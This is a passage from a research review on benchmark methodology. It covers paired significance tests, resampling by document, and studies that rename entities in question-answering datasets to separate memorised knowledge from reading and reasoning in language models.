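$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(36+12)/300 - 0.08^2}{300}} \approx 0.0226$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so it runs from about 3.6 to 12.4 points. If the evaluator had only the two scores and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be

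$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{300} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{300}} \approx 0.0347$$

and the interval would run from about 1.2 to 14.8 points. To match the precision of the paired comparison, the evaluator would need about 700 questions on each side.

Pairing helps because questions that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, and the paired calculation ignores this shared difficulty. The model got 204 questions right in both versions, compared with the roughly 173 expected if the results were unrelated.

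Even so, adding more questions only makes the estimate of the fall more precise. With a million pairs, an evaluator could be nearly certain that the fall was 8 points and still not know what caused it.

Losing memorised answers cannot explain the 12 questions that the model got right only after the alteration, because it cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. Some of these gains may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An evaluator can measure this variation by asking the original questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

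Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test would detect four times in five is 13.2 points with one answer per question. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

### Questions that share a document

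The calculation above assumes that the 300 questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one document or make several altered versions of it. If a program garbles a document while changing the names in it, the model may fail every question about it. Those failures have a single cause, and counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

Suppose the 300 questions come from 25 documents with 12 questions each, and that all the questions about a document change together. The 36 losses then come from three documents and the 12 gains from one. The fall is still 8 points, but with 25 independent observations instead of 300, the interval runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 23, so the alteration may have had no effect.

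Real questions are seldom so closely linked, but the correction can still be large. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he allowed for shared passages and 0.44 when he did not. The questions therefore provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. A program randomly draws as many documents as the benchmark contains, with repeats allowed. It keeps every question and altered version for each one, then calculates the fall in score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Tighidet and colleagues calculate their intervals this way because their 12,000 altered questions come from only 100 documents.

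Testing more versions of the same documents adds little precision. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which used 100 rewritten mathematics templates, concluded that a more precise result would need "more templates, not more instances per template". When Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' 5,000 altered problems, only 8 of the 20 models they retested showed a statistically significant change. For four of those eight, the change was no longer significant once they allowed for the larger numbers in the altered problems.

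### Reading a small gap

A model that does badly on the original questions has few correct answers to lose, so a small fall in its score does not necessarily indicate robust reasoning. If it can answer 30% of questions from the text and recalls 5% of the other answers, its score falls only from 33.5% to 30% when the evidence is altered, because it gets most questions wrong in both versions.

Tighidet and colleagues' results include a milder example. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell 1.4 points, from 78.3% to 76.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 3.4, from 95.7% to 92.3%. Ranking the models by the size of the fall alone would put Llama ahead, although it made about three times as many errors as Claude on the altered questions. Tighidet and colleagues therefore rank models by their score on those questions and report the fall beside it.

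They also report how many times larger the error rate becomes after the alteration. The ratio is 1.78 for Claude and 1.06 for Llama, so Claude's small error rate grew proportionally much more. The ratio is useful for models near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 96% looks minor but doubles the errors. But it doesn't identify the cause, because it is calculated from the same two scores as the gap. A fall from 85% to 70% doubles the error rate whether the model lost its memorised answers, followed false chains or faced invalid questions.

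A gap near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. Renaming might lower a model's score by five points by preventing recall, and raise it by five by removing real-world facts that had distracted the model from the passages. Gu and colleagues suggest that such distraction is why some models did slightly better with invented names when they had all the passages they needed.

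## Does accuracy still fall when only names and numbers change?

Two research groups have built the paired test that CofCA lacked, in which a model answers each question once with real names and once with invented ones. Gu and colleagues found that models given all the supporting passages did as well or better with invented names, but Tighidet and colleagues found that all nine of their models did worse.

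### SynthWorlds: the same facts under two sets of names

Gu and colleagues took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and gave every named person, place and thing an invented name of the same type. Related names stay related, so when Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver, after whom the city was named, becomes Altheon Metronis. They moved every date 39 years later, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. They left out other numbers because some would reveal the original, as a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest under any name.

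GPT-5-mini then wrote a page about each entity using only the invented names, to keep it from adding outside facts, such as something about Vienna on a page about Austria. A second step put the real names back. This produced two sets of 6,290 pages with nearly identical sentences. In one set, Mumbai dates from 1507 and is twinned with Honolulu, and in the other, Crescendo dates from 1546 and is twinned with Jaspis. Gu and colleagues removed any page whose subject GPT-5-mini could still identify when told that the names were disguised.

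The 1,200 paired questions use MuSiQue's six shapes and combine two to four facts, each from a different page. One asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the difference between a model's scores on the two versions:

$$\mathrm{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

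They tested six models and reported overall question-answering scores for four. Each cell below shows the F1 with real names, the F1 with invented names, and the difference in brackets.

| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) |
| One search | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) |
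| Repeated searches | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) |
| All supporting passages | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

In the last row, the model receives ten documents, including every supporting one. This condition is the most similar to the standard benchmarks, and the gap disappears or reverses. For every model except GPT-5-mini, the score with invented names is higher by enough that the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

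Even here, the earlier formula *k*(1 − *r*), with the no-document scores as *k* and the invented-name scores as *r*, predicts that memory would raise scores on real names by 2 to 4 points. Scores were instead 2 to 10 points lower with real names than with invented ones.

Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to stored knowledge distracting models from the passages, and one of their example questions shows how this could happen. It asks in what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story, and the reference answer is 1971. The screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, also won that award in 1968, so a model with stored knowledge of his career could defensibly give that year instead. When the names are invented, the model can get the answer only from the text.

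Scoring may also favour the invented names. The corpus labels one emperor "William I, German Emperor", and a model that answered "William I" would get an F1 of only 0.67. Real people tend to have several forms of their name, while an invented person usually has one. Some of the advantage of invented names may come from flaws in the real-name version, and this could hide a small benefit from familiar names.

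### Why the gap returns when a model has to search

With a single search, the gap is at least as large as with no documents, mainly because the search program finds fewer of the supporting pages when the names are invented. Its top five results contained about 56% of those pages with real names and 45% with invented ones.

Gu and colleagues used HippoRAG 2, a system in which a language model indexes the pages and a second model matches them to the question by meaning. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) had found that search models of this general kind, which compare texts through learned numerical representations, do poorly on rare entities. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that adding a search step can't fully make up for gaps in a language model's knowledge of obscure entities, because the search is weakest on those entities too.

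The difference narrowed when Gemini could alternate between searching and reasoning. Its searches then found 60.6% of the supporting pages under real names and 57.5% under invented ones, and its score gap fell from 20.1 to 8.5 points. With real names, the two gpt-oss models scored lower with repeated searches than with a single search because they struggled to follow the required format.

A missing page also lowers accuracy more when the names are invented. If the search misses the page on Ryan Reynolds, a model may still have learned his birthplace in training, but it can't have learned anything about Derek Veylan. The published scores do not show how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from the poorer search. Giving a model the same incomplete set of pages in both versions would separate the two effects.

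Memory helps in a similar way in a second SynthWorlds task, where the model has to follow links from a starting page to a target page, as in the game played on Wikipedia. All six models reached the target more often with real names, by 9 to 22 percentage points, even when they could read the full text of each page they visited. In 35% of its steps, GPT-5-mini mentioned something that had not appeared on any page it had visited. Knowing that Ghent is in Belgium, for example, helps a model choose a link before it has read the linked page. In SynthWorlds, then, real names help models find information but not use information they have already been given.

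### MemoReason: renamed Wikipedia introductions

Tighidet and colleagues started from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted 12 questions for each, and 15 people checked the drafts and corrected nearly half of them. A program then produced ten versions of each document with different invented names, numbers and dates, giving 12,000 altered questions. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, the dead and injured still add up to the total number of casualties, events stay in order, and new numbers stay fairly close to the originals.

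One renamed passage evidently began as the article on France. In it, Velanthor is liberated in 1938, and Tarvien Molquesp forms the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", a semi-presidential system, in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. France was liberated in 1944 and de Gaulle's Fifth Republic began in 1958, so the answer for the real events would be 14. The correct answer for the renamed passage is 11, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9.

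Each document has twelve questions, one for each combination of four question types and three kinds of answer. The types are look-up questions and questions that require reasoning about arithmetic, time, or other inferences. The answer may change with the renaming, stay the same, or be missing from the document, in which case the model should reply that the answer cannot be determined.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, renamed | Fall, all questions | Fall, reasoning with changed answers | Fall, look-up with changed answers |
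|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 7.8* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.0* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 7.0* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 5.4* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 4.2* |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 9.3* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
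| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Falls are in percentage points. The falls on reasoning questions with changed answers are statistically significant for every model. In the last column, asterisks mark the significant falls.

Accuracy still falls in a paired test, but much less than in CofCA's main comparison or SeedRG's. Overall, it falls by 1.3 to 5.3 points. The drop is larger on reasoning questions with changed answers, and within that group it is largest on inference questions, at 7.4 to 15.7 points.

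### Look-up questions fall too

All nine models did worse on look-up questions after renaming, six of them significantly. On questions with changed answers, the average fall was 5.5 points for look-up and 7.2 for reasoning. This suggests that renaming does not mainly expose weak reasoning, because scores on look-up questions would then barely have fallen.

Renaming raised the error rate proportionally more on look-up questions than on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues report how many renamed questions each model got wrong, and subtracting the fall in accuracy from that error rate gives the rate on the original questions. Averaged over the nine models, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 7.5% on look-up questions, nearly four times as high, and from 17.4% to 24.6% on reasoning questions, an increase of about 40%. Renaming therefore takes away something models need even to find a stated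 fact in a short document.

The drop could come from losing memorised answers, but the models would have to remember a great deal. GPT-OSS-20B got 1% of the original look-up questions wrong and 8% of the renamed ones. For memory to explain the difference, the model would have to recall the answers to seven of every eight original questions that it could not answer from the text. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a much smaller model, would have to recall about three in four. The topics are famous, so some recall is likely, but those shares are high for models of this size. On SynthWorlds, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of only 17.1 without documents. Tighidet and colleagues do not report accuracy without the text, which would be a simple way to check how much the models recall.

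Faulty questions can explain only part of the fall. Llama-3.1-8B got 3.9% of the renamed look-up questions wrong. If models always fail a question with no valid answer, at most 3.9% of these questions were faulty, and the faults caused at most about four of the seven points that GPT-OSS-20B lost. On the harder reasoning questions, the best model got 10.8% of the renamed versions wrong. That is more than the average fall, so error rates alone can't rule out faults as the whole cause there. Human review makes that many faults unlikely, though. One audit found 15 problematic questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the team corrected them before release.

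### Unchanged answers and more reasoning

Accuracy fell much less when the correct answer stayed the same. On reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same, the nine models' results ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 1.5-point gain, and only three models lost significantly. The average loss was about 2 points, compared with 7 when the answer changed. On look-up questions, the average loss was 1.5 points when the answer stayed the same and 5.5 when it changed.

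Loss of recall alone does not obviously predict this difference, because a model that no longer recognises France in the passage can't recall facts about France, whether or not the correct answer has changed. One possible explanation is that the new answers are harder to give. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reproduce frequent names more accurately than rare ones, and that frequency matters more than the number of tokens in the name. Models do considerably better when the name is in the text, because they can copy it, but they still reproduce frequent names more accurately. However, the questions with unchanged answers are a different set, and models may have memorised fewer of their answers.

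Tighidet and colleagues also used the unchanged answers to separate the effect of names from that of numbers and dates in three models. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates changed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and a statistically insignificant 1.7 when only the names changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think had no significant loss from either change. Both kinds of replacement can therefore lower scores, but neither did so in all three models.

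More reasoning raised accuracy, but accuracy was still lower on the renamed questions than on the originals. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, scored higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points on the renamed ones. The two models differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. The GPT-OSS models allow a cleaner test because their reasoning effort is adjustable.

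| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning effort | Original | Renamed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best accuracy on both the original and renamed questions. The accuracy gap between the two did not differ significantly across effort levels, so extra effort probably did not change it much. If the models were failing on renamed questions because they skipped steps, longer reasoning should have helped more on those questions than on the originals.

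### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement between SynthWorlds and MemoReason must come from their tests, not their choice of models, because both papers tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. With invented names, GPT-OSS-20B scored 10.3 points higher in SynthWorlds when it had all the passages, but 3.1 points lower in MemoReason.

The most important difference is probably the text. MemoReason's original text is Wikipedia prose on famous topics, which models have very likely seen many times in training, so renaming disrupts familiar sentences as well as removing familiar facts. In SynthWorlds, a language model wrote both versions, so the real names appear in sentences that no model had seen before. The real-name text is also somewhat unnatural because it strings together database entries, such as the fact that Mumbai "is described in" the Nuttall Encyclopædia. Familiarity has little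 chance to help models on such text.

Changed numbers could also lower accuracy. SynthWorlds moves all dates by the same amount, so the number of years between two events is the same in both versions. MemoReason draws new values, which can make the arithmetic harder, as larger numbers did in the altered GSM8K problems. But numbers cannot be the main cause, because accuracy fell most on the inference questions, which are not primarily about numbers or dates.

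The effect of using single documents is less clear. MemoReason replaces all the names and values in one introduction, so a model has to keep track of many unfamiliar ones at once. SynthWorlds spreads its facts over several pages and adds distractors, which should make its questions harder. This design also makes it more similar to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. MemoReason tests reasoning within one document, so its clear result may not carry over to questions that combine several passages.

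Accuracy barely changed in a third paired test, which suggests that using real prose is not enough to cause a fall. *STAGE* (2026) tests models on 5,010 questions about 151 film screenplays, and each question requires evidence from several scenes. It changes the names of characters and of some places and organisations, but not the numbers, and a search program supplies the relevant scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.6% with the original names and 60.8% with the new ones. The other three models' scores changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points, and none of the four changes was significant. The confidence interval for Claude's change runs from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.5-point rise, so a fall as large as the 3.4 points it lost on MemoReason is unlikely.

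But if memory gave models an advantage, renaming in *STAGE* left much of it in place. Without any scenes, Claude answered 19.8% of the questions correctly under the original names and 17.0% under the new ones. A question can describe enough of the plot to identify the film or make the answer guessable. The new names can also be close to the old ones, as when Violet Weston becomes Vivian Weston in *August: Osage County*. The result is therefore better evidence that ordinary replacement names do little harm than that models don't benefit from what they remember.

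### How familiar names could help a model read

Familiar names may make a text easier for a model to read even when it does not know the answer, so the results could reflect something between recalling the answer and reasoning without any help from memory. Tighidet and colleagues favour a broad effect of this kind, partly because wrong answers to renamed questions seldom repeat the original fact.

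The passage about France shows how this could happen. A model that reads "the Fifth Republic" has already learned that this is a system of government, that de Gaulle is a person and that the republic came after the liberation, so it can go straight to the two dates and subtract. In the renamed version, it has to infer from the text what the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" is. The new name is also misleading, because a council is usually a body of people, not a semi-presidential system. Renaming therefore adds steps before the subtraction, and an error in any of them may lead the model to the wrong date.

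Results from another task support this explanation. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models can recognise mock politeness in dialogue. It replaced the characters' names in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept all of the evidence, including the dialogue, ranks and relationships. Four of five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. Models may have read about these scenes in training, so the names could also have helped them recall an interpretation. The models' thinking mode was also off, and longer reasoning might have reduced the loss.

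Yan and colleagues found that SpanBERT, which is trained by hiding whole stretches of text instead of single tokens, was more robust to renaming than RoBERTa, although the two had similar accuracy on the original questions. Further training that hid entity names also improved robustness. These results suggest that part of the sensitivity to names comes from how a model learned to process them rather than from a lack of reasoning ability.

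There is also substantial evidence against this explanation. In SynthWorlds, models that had all the passages did no better with familiar names, though they should have if familiar names always made reading easier. If the explanation were right, accuracy should also fall more when an evaluator removes names that are more frequent in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each document's names occur in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and found no clear relationship with the fall in accuracy (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). However, all 100 documents cover famous topics, so the test could have missed a difference between well-known and obscure names.

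Names can also carry information needed to answer a question, so replacing them can remove more than familiarity. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Once a placeholder replaces "Europe", a reader cannot know which continent the question is about. MemoReason's rules and human checks guard against obvious cases, but they could miss subtler ones, like the earlier link between Glasgow and Scotland.

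### A test on MuSiQue itself

Neither experiment used the questions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. SeedRG did rename HotpotQA questions, but only 74 of them, and probably left some without an answer. The most informative next step would be to rename MuSiQue in full, including the question, the answer and all 20 passages, and to test each question in four versions:

| | Wikipedia's sentences | Machine-written sentences |
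|---|---|---|
| Real names | The original question | Same facts, new wording |
| Invented names | New names, same wording | New names, new wording |

If invented names lower scores only in the left-hand column, models were benefiting from familiar prose. If they lower scores equally in both columns, the names themselves matter. If they lower scores in neither, the losses on MemoReason probably come from its changed numbers, its crowded documents or its especially famous topics, and do not carry over to multi-hop benchmarks.

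MuSiQue is the best choice of the three because every question comes with its single-hop parts. Evaluators could ask each part separately, under both sets of names, and see whether accuracy on the full question falls more than the drops on its parts would predict. Another version could use common names that identify nobody, such as Mary Johnson, to keep models from using stored facts without introducing strange words. No-context accuracy on every version would show how much recall the renaming had removed.

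Such a test is feasible. Tao and colleagues have already put newly coined names into 790 MuSiQue questions, and people who checked 100 of them accepted 98. In the two rejected questions, a pronoun referred to the wrong person. Tao and colleagues left the old names in the background text, so a full renaming would take more work, and checkers would have to look for links that depend on the real names. If answers change between versions about as often as in the earlier 300-question example, roughly 1,400 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall.

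## Do the wrong answers repeat real-world facts?

If a model's memory overrides the passages, its wrong answers should match real-world facts. For example, when the *UHF* passages name Daniel Harlow as Orion's founder, a model relying on memory should still answer "Mike Medavoy". An evaluator can test for this by comparing each wrong answer with the original answer key.

Few evaluators have published a comparison of models' wrong answers with real-world facts. The most detailed one comes from Tighidet and colleagues. The models they tested lost accuracy on MemoReason's renamed documents but rarely gave the original answers.

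### Two ways to count old answers

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the usual measure. They took questions about single passages and replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passage. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They then sorted the model's answers into the original answer, the substituted answer and anything else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substituted ones, the memorisation ratio is

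$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The memorisation ratio excludes answers that match neither the edited text nor the original answer. An evaluator can include them by calculating the share of all errors that repeat the original answer. Suppose a model answers 100 edited questions. It follows the text on 60, gives the original answer on 12 and gives some other answer on 28. The memorisation ratio is 12/72, or 16.7%, while the share of errors that repeat the original answer is 12/40, or 30%.

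The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the evaluator adds false chains to the same passages, and they mislead the model on another 20 questions:

| | Follows the text | Old answer | Other answer | Memorisation ratio | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited passages | 60 | 12 | 28 | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| With false chains | 40 | 12 | 48 | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The model gives the old answer equally often in both rows. The ratio rises because fewer answers follow the text, and the old answer's share of errors falls because the model makes more errors of other kinds. Reporting the counts of old answers, answers that follow the text, and other errors would make this clear.

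A low figure on either measure can also mean that the model couldn't recall the original answer in the first place, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes of the memorisation ratio. If the model could give 30 of the 100 original answers without a passage, then it gave the old answer in 12 of those 30 cases, or 40%. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, but a model can do that by reading the passage. Two recent papers are stricter. *FIDES* (2026) drops questions that the model can't answer without a passage, and *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests each model only on facts it has already recalled correctly.

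### Early results from trained readers

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model they trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The memorisation ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, and 1.5% on the rest. T5 was therefore mostly repeating answers it had learned from that training set, which is closer to contamination than to general knowledge.

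The training method also affected how often models gave memorised answers. Worse retrieval during training led to more of them, and T5 had learned to answer from a single retrieved passage, which often lacked the answer. For a system trained with many passages per question, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia benchmark.

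A second kind of model in the 2021 experiments could only copy its answer from the passage. It almost never gave the original answer, because the substitution had removed that answer from the text. But it still chose something other than the substituted answer on at least 15% of the questions it had previously got right. Substitution can therefore cause errors that do not repeat the old fact.

Some of these errors don't come from a conflict with memory. In a control test, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The altered passage didn't contradict what T5 had learned, but at least 15% of its answers still matched neither name. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were variants of the original answer that exact match had rejected. Exact match can also miss the original answer when the substitute is a different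 entity. When a passage replaced the Houston Astros with "Hodgson", the answer "the astros" was scored as neither the original nor the substitute.

### MemoReason's wrong answers

Tighidet and colleagues checked the wrong answers that nine recent models gave on renamed documents, using only questions whose correct answer had changed. A language model judged whether each wrong answer meant the same as the answer that was correct before the renaming. The reported rate of such matches was between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions and at most 1.0% on look-up questions.

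These rates are probably averages across questions rather than simple shares of the wrong answers. In a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues calculate the share for each question's failed versions and then average over all questions, counting zero for any question the model never failed. The main figures appear to use the same method. Six models have a rate of 1.0% on look-up questions, which cannot be a simple share because each model gave between 41 and 80 wrong answers, and one old answer among 80 would already be 1.25%.

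The actual share of errors could therefore be higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions, each in ten renamed versions, so at most it gave the old answer to all ten versions of six questions. That would be 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 18%. The same calculation gives a maximum below 18% for each of the other eight models. Even 60 old answers would explain only 2 of the 7.8 points that Claude lost on these questions, so direct copying from memory was a minor cause of the fall, whichever way the rate is calculated.

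However, full renaming leaves little to prompt recall of the original answer. The annotators also reworded some descriptions that would have identified the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

The follow-up test addresses this objection by keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates. The rate rose for all four models tested, as the memory view predicts, but only slightly. Claude's went from 2.0% to 2.8%, and the highest was 3.2%. Some questions probably have names as their answers, which would not have changed. A wrong answer to one of these questions cannot match the original answer, which is still correct, so including them would lower the rate.

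Recall can also cause an error that matches neither answer key. In the question about the years between France's liberation and its new system of government, the answer was 11 in the renamed version and 14 in reality. If the passage kept the real names, a model might take the altered date of the liberation, 1938, from the text but recall that the Fifth Republic began in 1958, and answer 20. An evaluator who looks only for "14" would miss that the model had used memory, and would have to check the dates it used as well as its final answer to detect this.

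Questions whose answers are not in the document provide another check. When the document uses real names, a model might answer from memory instead of refusing. If so, renaming should make it refuse more often. On reasoning questions of this kind, two of the nine models did significantly better after renaming, by 4.2 and 2.3 points, but another did significantly worse, by 5.5 points. Answering from memory is therefore not a consistent problem across these models.

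### When only some of the names change

Tighidet and colleagues mixed real and invented facts by randomly replacing between 10% and 90% of the names, numbers and dates in documents. The familiar names that remain can prompt recall of facts that the document has changed. If losing familiar content were the only cause of errors, accuracy should keep falling as the share replaced rises. If conflict with memorized facts also causes errors, accuracy should be lowest somewhere in the middle and then recover, because a fully renamed document contradicts none of those facts.

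The results fit the second pattern only weakly. Accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the items had changed. When everything was replaced, it rose from that low by 0.42 to 0.87 points for six of the seven models and barely changed for the seventh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with everything replaced. On these figures, conflict lowers Claude's accuracy by about 0.4 points, in addition to the 3.4 points it loses from full renaming.

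Tighidet and colleagues have not shown that the recoveries are statistically significant. The lowest of several noisy scores will tend to be below the final one by chance, and the seven models' results are not independent because they all answered questions about the same documents. Even a real dip might not come from models recalling real facts, since a document in which a real president governs an invented country may be harder to follow. Counting the old answers at each level of replacement would help, because if the models are recalling real facts, those answers should be most common where accuracy is lowest.

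### Recent models given a false statement

Recent models mostly follow a false statement that directly answers the question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 single-hop questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put a sentence naming the wrong person before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, following it only 72% of the time for the best-known subjects.

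Models were less likely to follow a source that disagreed with them when they had already answered the question, without help, earlier in the conversation. In that version, Claude followed the new source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time. All five models were more likely to keep their answer if the subject was well known. An evaluator who asks for the answer first and shows the passages later will therefore see more answers from memory than one who supplies the passages from the start, as multi-hop benchmarks do.

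The wording of the instruction has an even larger effect. In a second experiment, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) told eight versions of recent models to answer only from the document. The models gave the document's false answer between 95% and 99% of the time and never gave the true one.

These results suggest that conflict with memory explains only a small part of the fall in scores on CRiT-QA, where Yun and colleagues also told models to rely only on the passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.2 points when the facts changed. In an unbranched CRiT-QA question, only the first hop contradicts something the model could know, because the later hops concern invented people and places. If Gemini rejected the false fact at that hop 2% or 3% of the time, it would lose no more than 2 or 3 points. But that rate comes from a different Gemini model and one-sentence documents.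 Models could reject false facts more often when the facts are spread over several passages and the model already knows the final answer.

### Conflicts in multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions create conflicts that single-hop tests miss, since a model can accept one edited fact and overlook another. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that keep edited facts in a separate store and look them up while answering. One question is where the current First Lady of the United States was born, and the edited fact concerns who is president. If the model generates the sub-question "Who is the First Lady?", it may answer from memory and never look up the president.

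When an evaluator edits several hops, a model that ignores one of the edits can give an answer that matches neither the original answer nor the edited one. Suppose the edited passages name Paramount as the distributor of *UHF* and Daniel Harlow as the founder of Paramount. A model that takes Paramount from the text but the founder from memory might answer "Adolph Zukor". This error comes from memory, but it would not count towards the memorisation ratio or the share of errors that repeat the original answer.

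Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, make the strongest recent claim that memory is the main problem. They built 2,639 multi-hop questions by changing intermediate facts in questions that a model could already answer. They write that the dominant failure was answering from outdated memory, but they do not report what share of errors it accounted for. They tested older models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o.

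One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on the claim that misplaced trust in memory is the main cause of errors. The system has one component that chooses between the model's memory and the retrieved text, and another that repairs faulty reasoning, such as skipped steps and loops. On an existing benchmark of edited facts, GPT-3.5 scored 61.3% with an earlier method, 64.0% with the first component and 67.9% with the second. If the claim were right, the first component should have helped more. But that component may be a poor remedy, because it keeps the model's own answer when the model is confident, and that answer is likely to be outdated if the fact has been edited.

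*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) examines a harder task, in which a model has to combine a false premise with a fact it learned in training. One example is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", the model must set aside the real location of Paris but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

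Their main experiment used yes-or-no questions about causes. One premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with what they had learned in training, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%.

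Yamin and colleagues describe two opposite failures. A model may ignore the context and answer from stored facts, or it may apply a premise from the context even when it is irrelevant to the question. For example, a model given the false premise that New York is in Canada might also put the Eiffel Tower in Canada. Small models that they trained from scratch tended to make this second mistake. After further training on false premises, these models learned to repeat whatever place the premise named, and never did well when the premise was irrelevant.

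The low scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 do not carry over directly to altered versions of HotpotQA or MuSiQue. Those benchmarks are meant to supply every fact the model needs, so that it can ignore its memory. The basic prompt in the causal experiment also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", whereas CRiT-QA and MemoReason tell them to use only the text. The experiment's answers were only "yes" or "no", so a score near 50% could reflect either recall or confusion.

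The second failure closely resembles following a false chain in multi-hop benchmarks. Tao and colleagues counted how often wrong answers on their altered MuSiQue questions exactly matched the end of a planted false chain, and found that between 64.3% and 69.5% did for each model. So at most about a third of the errors could have repeated the original real-world answers. In this test, the models' main problem was choosing the wrong statement from the text they were given.

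### Whether the old answer is an error

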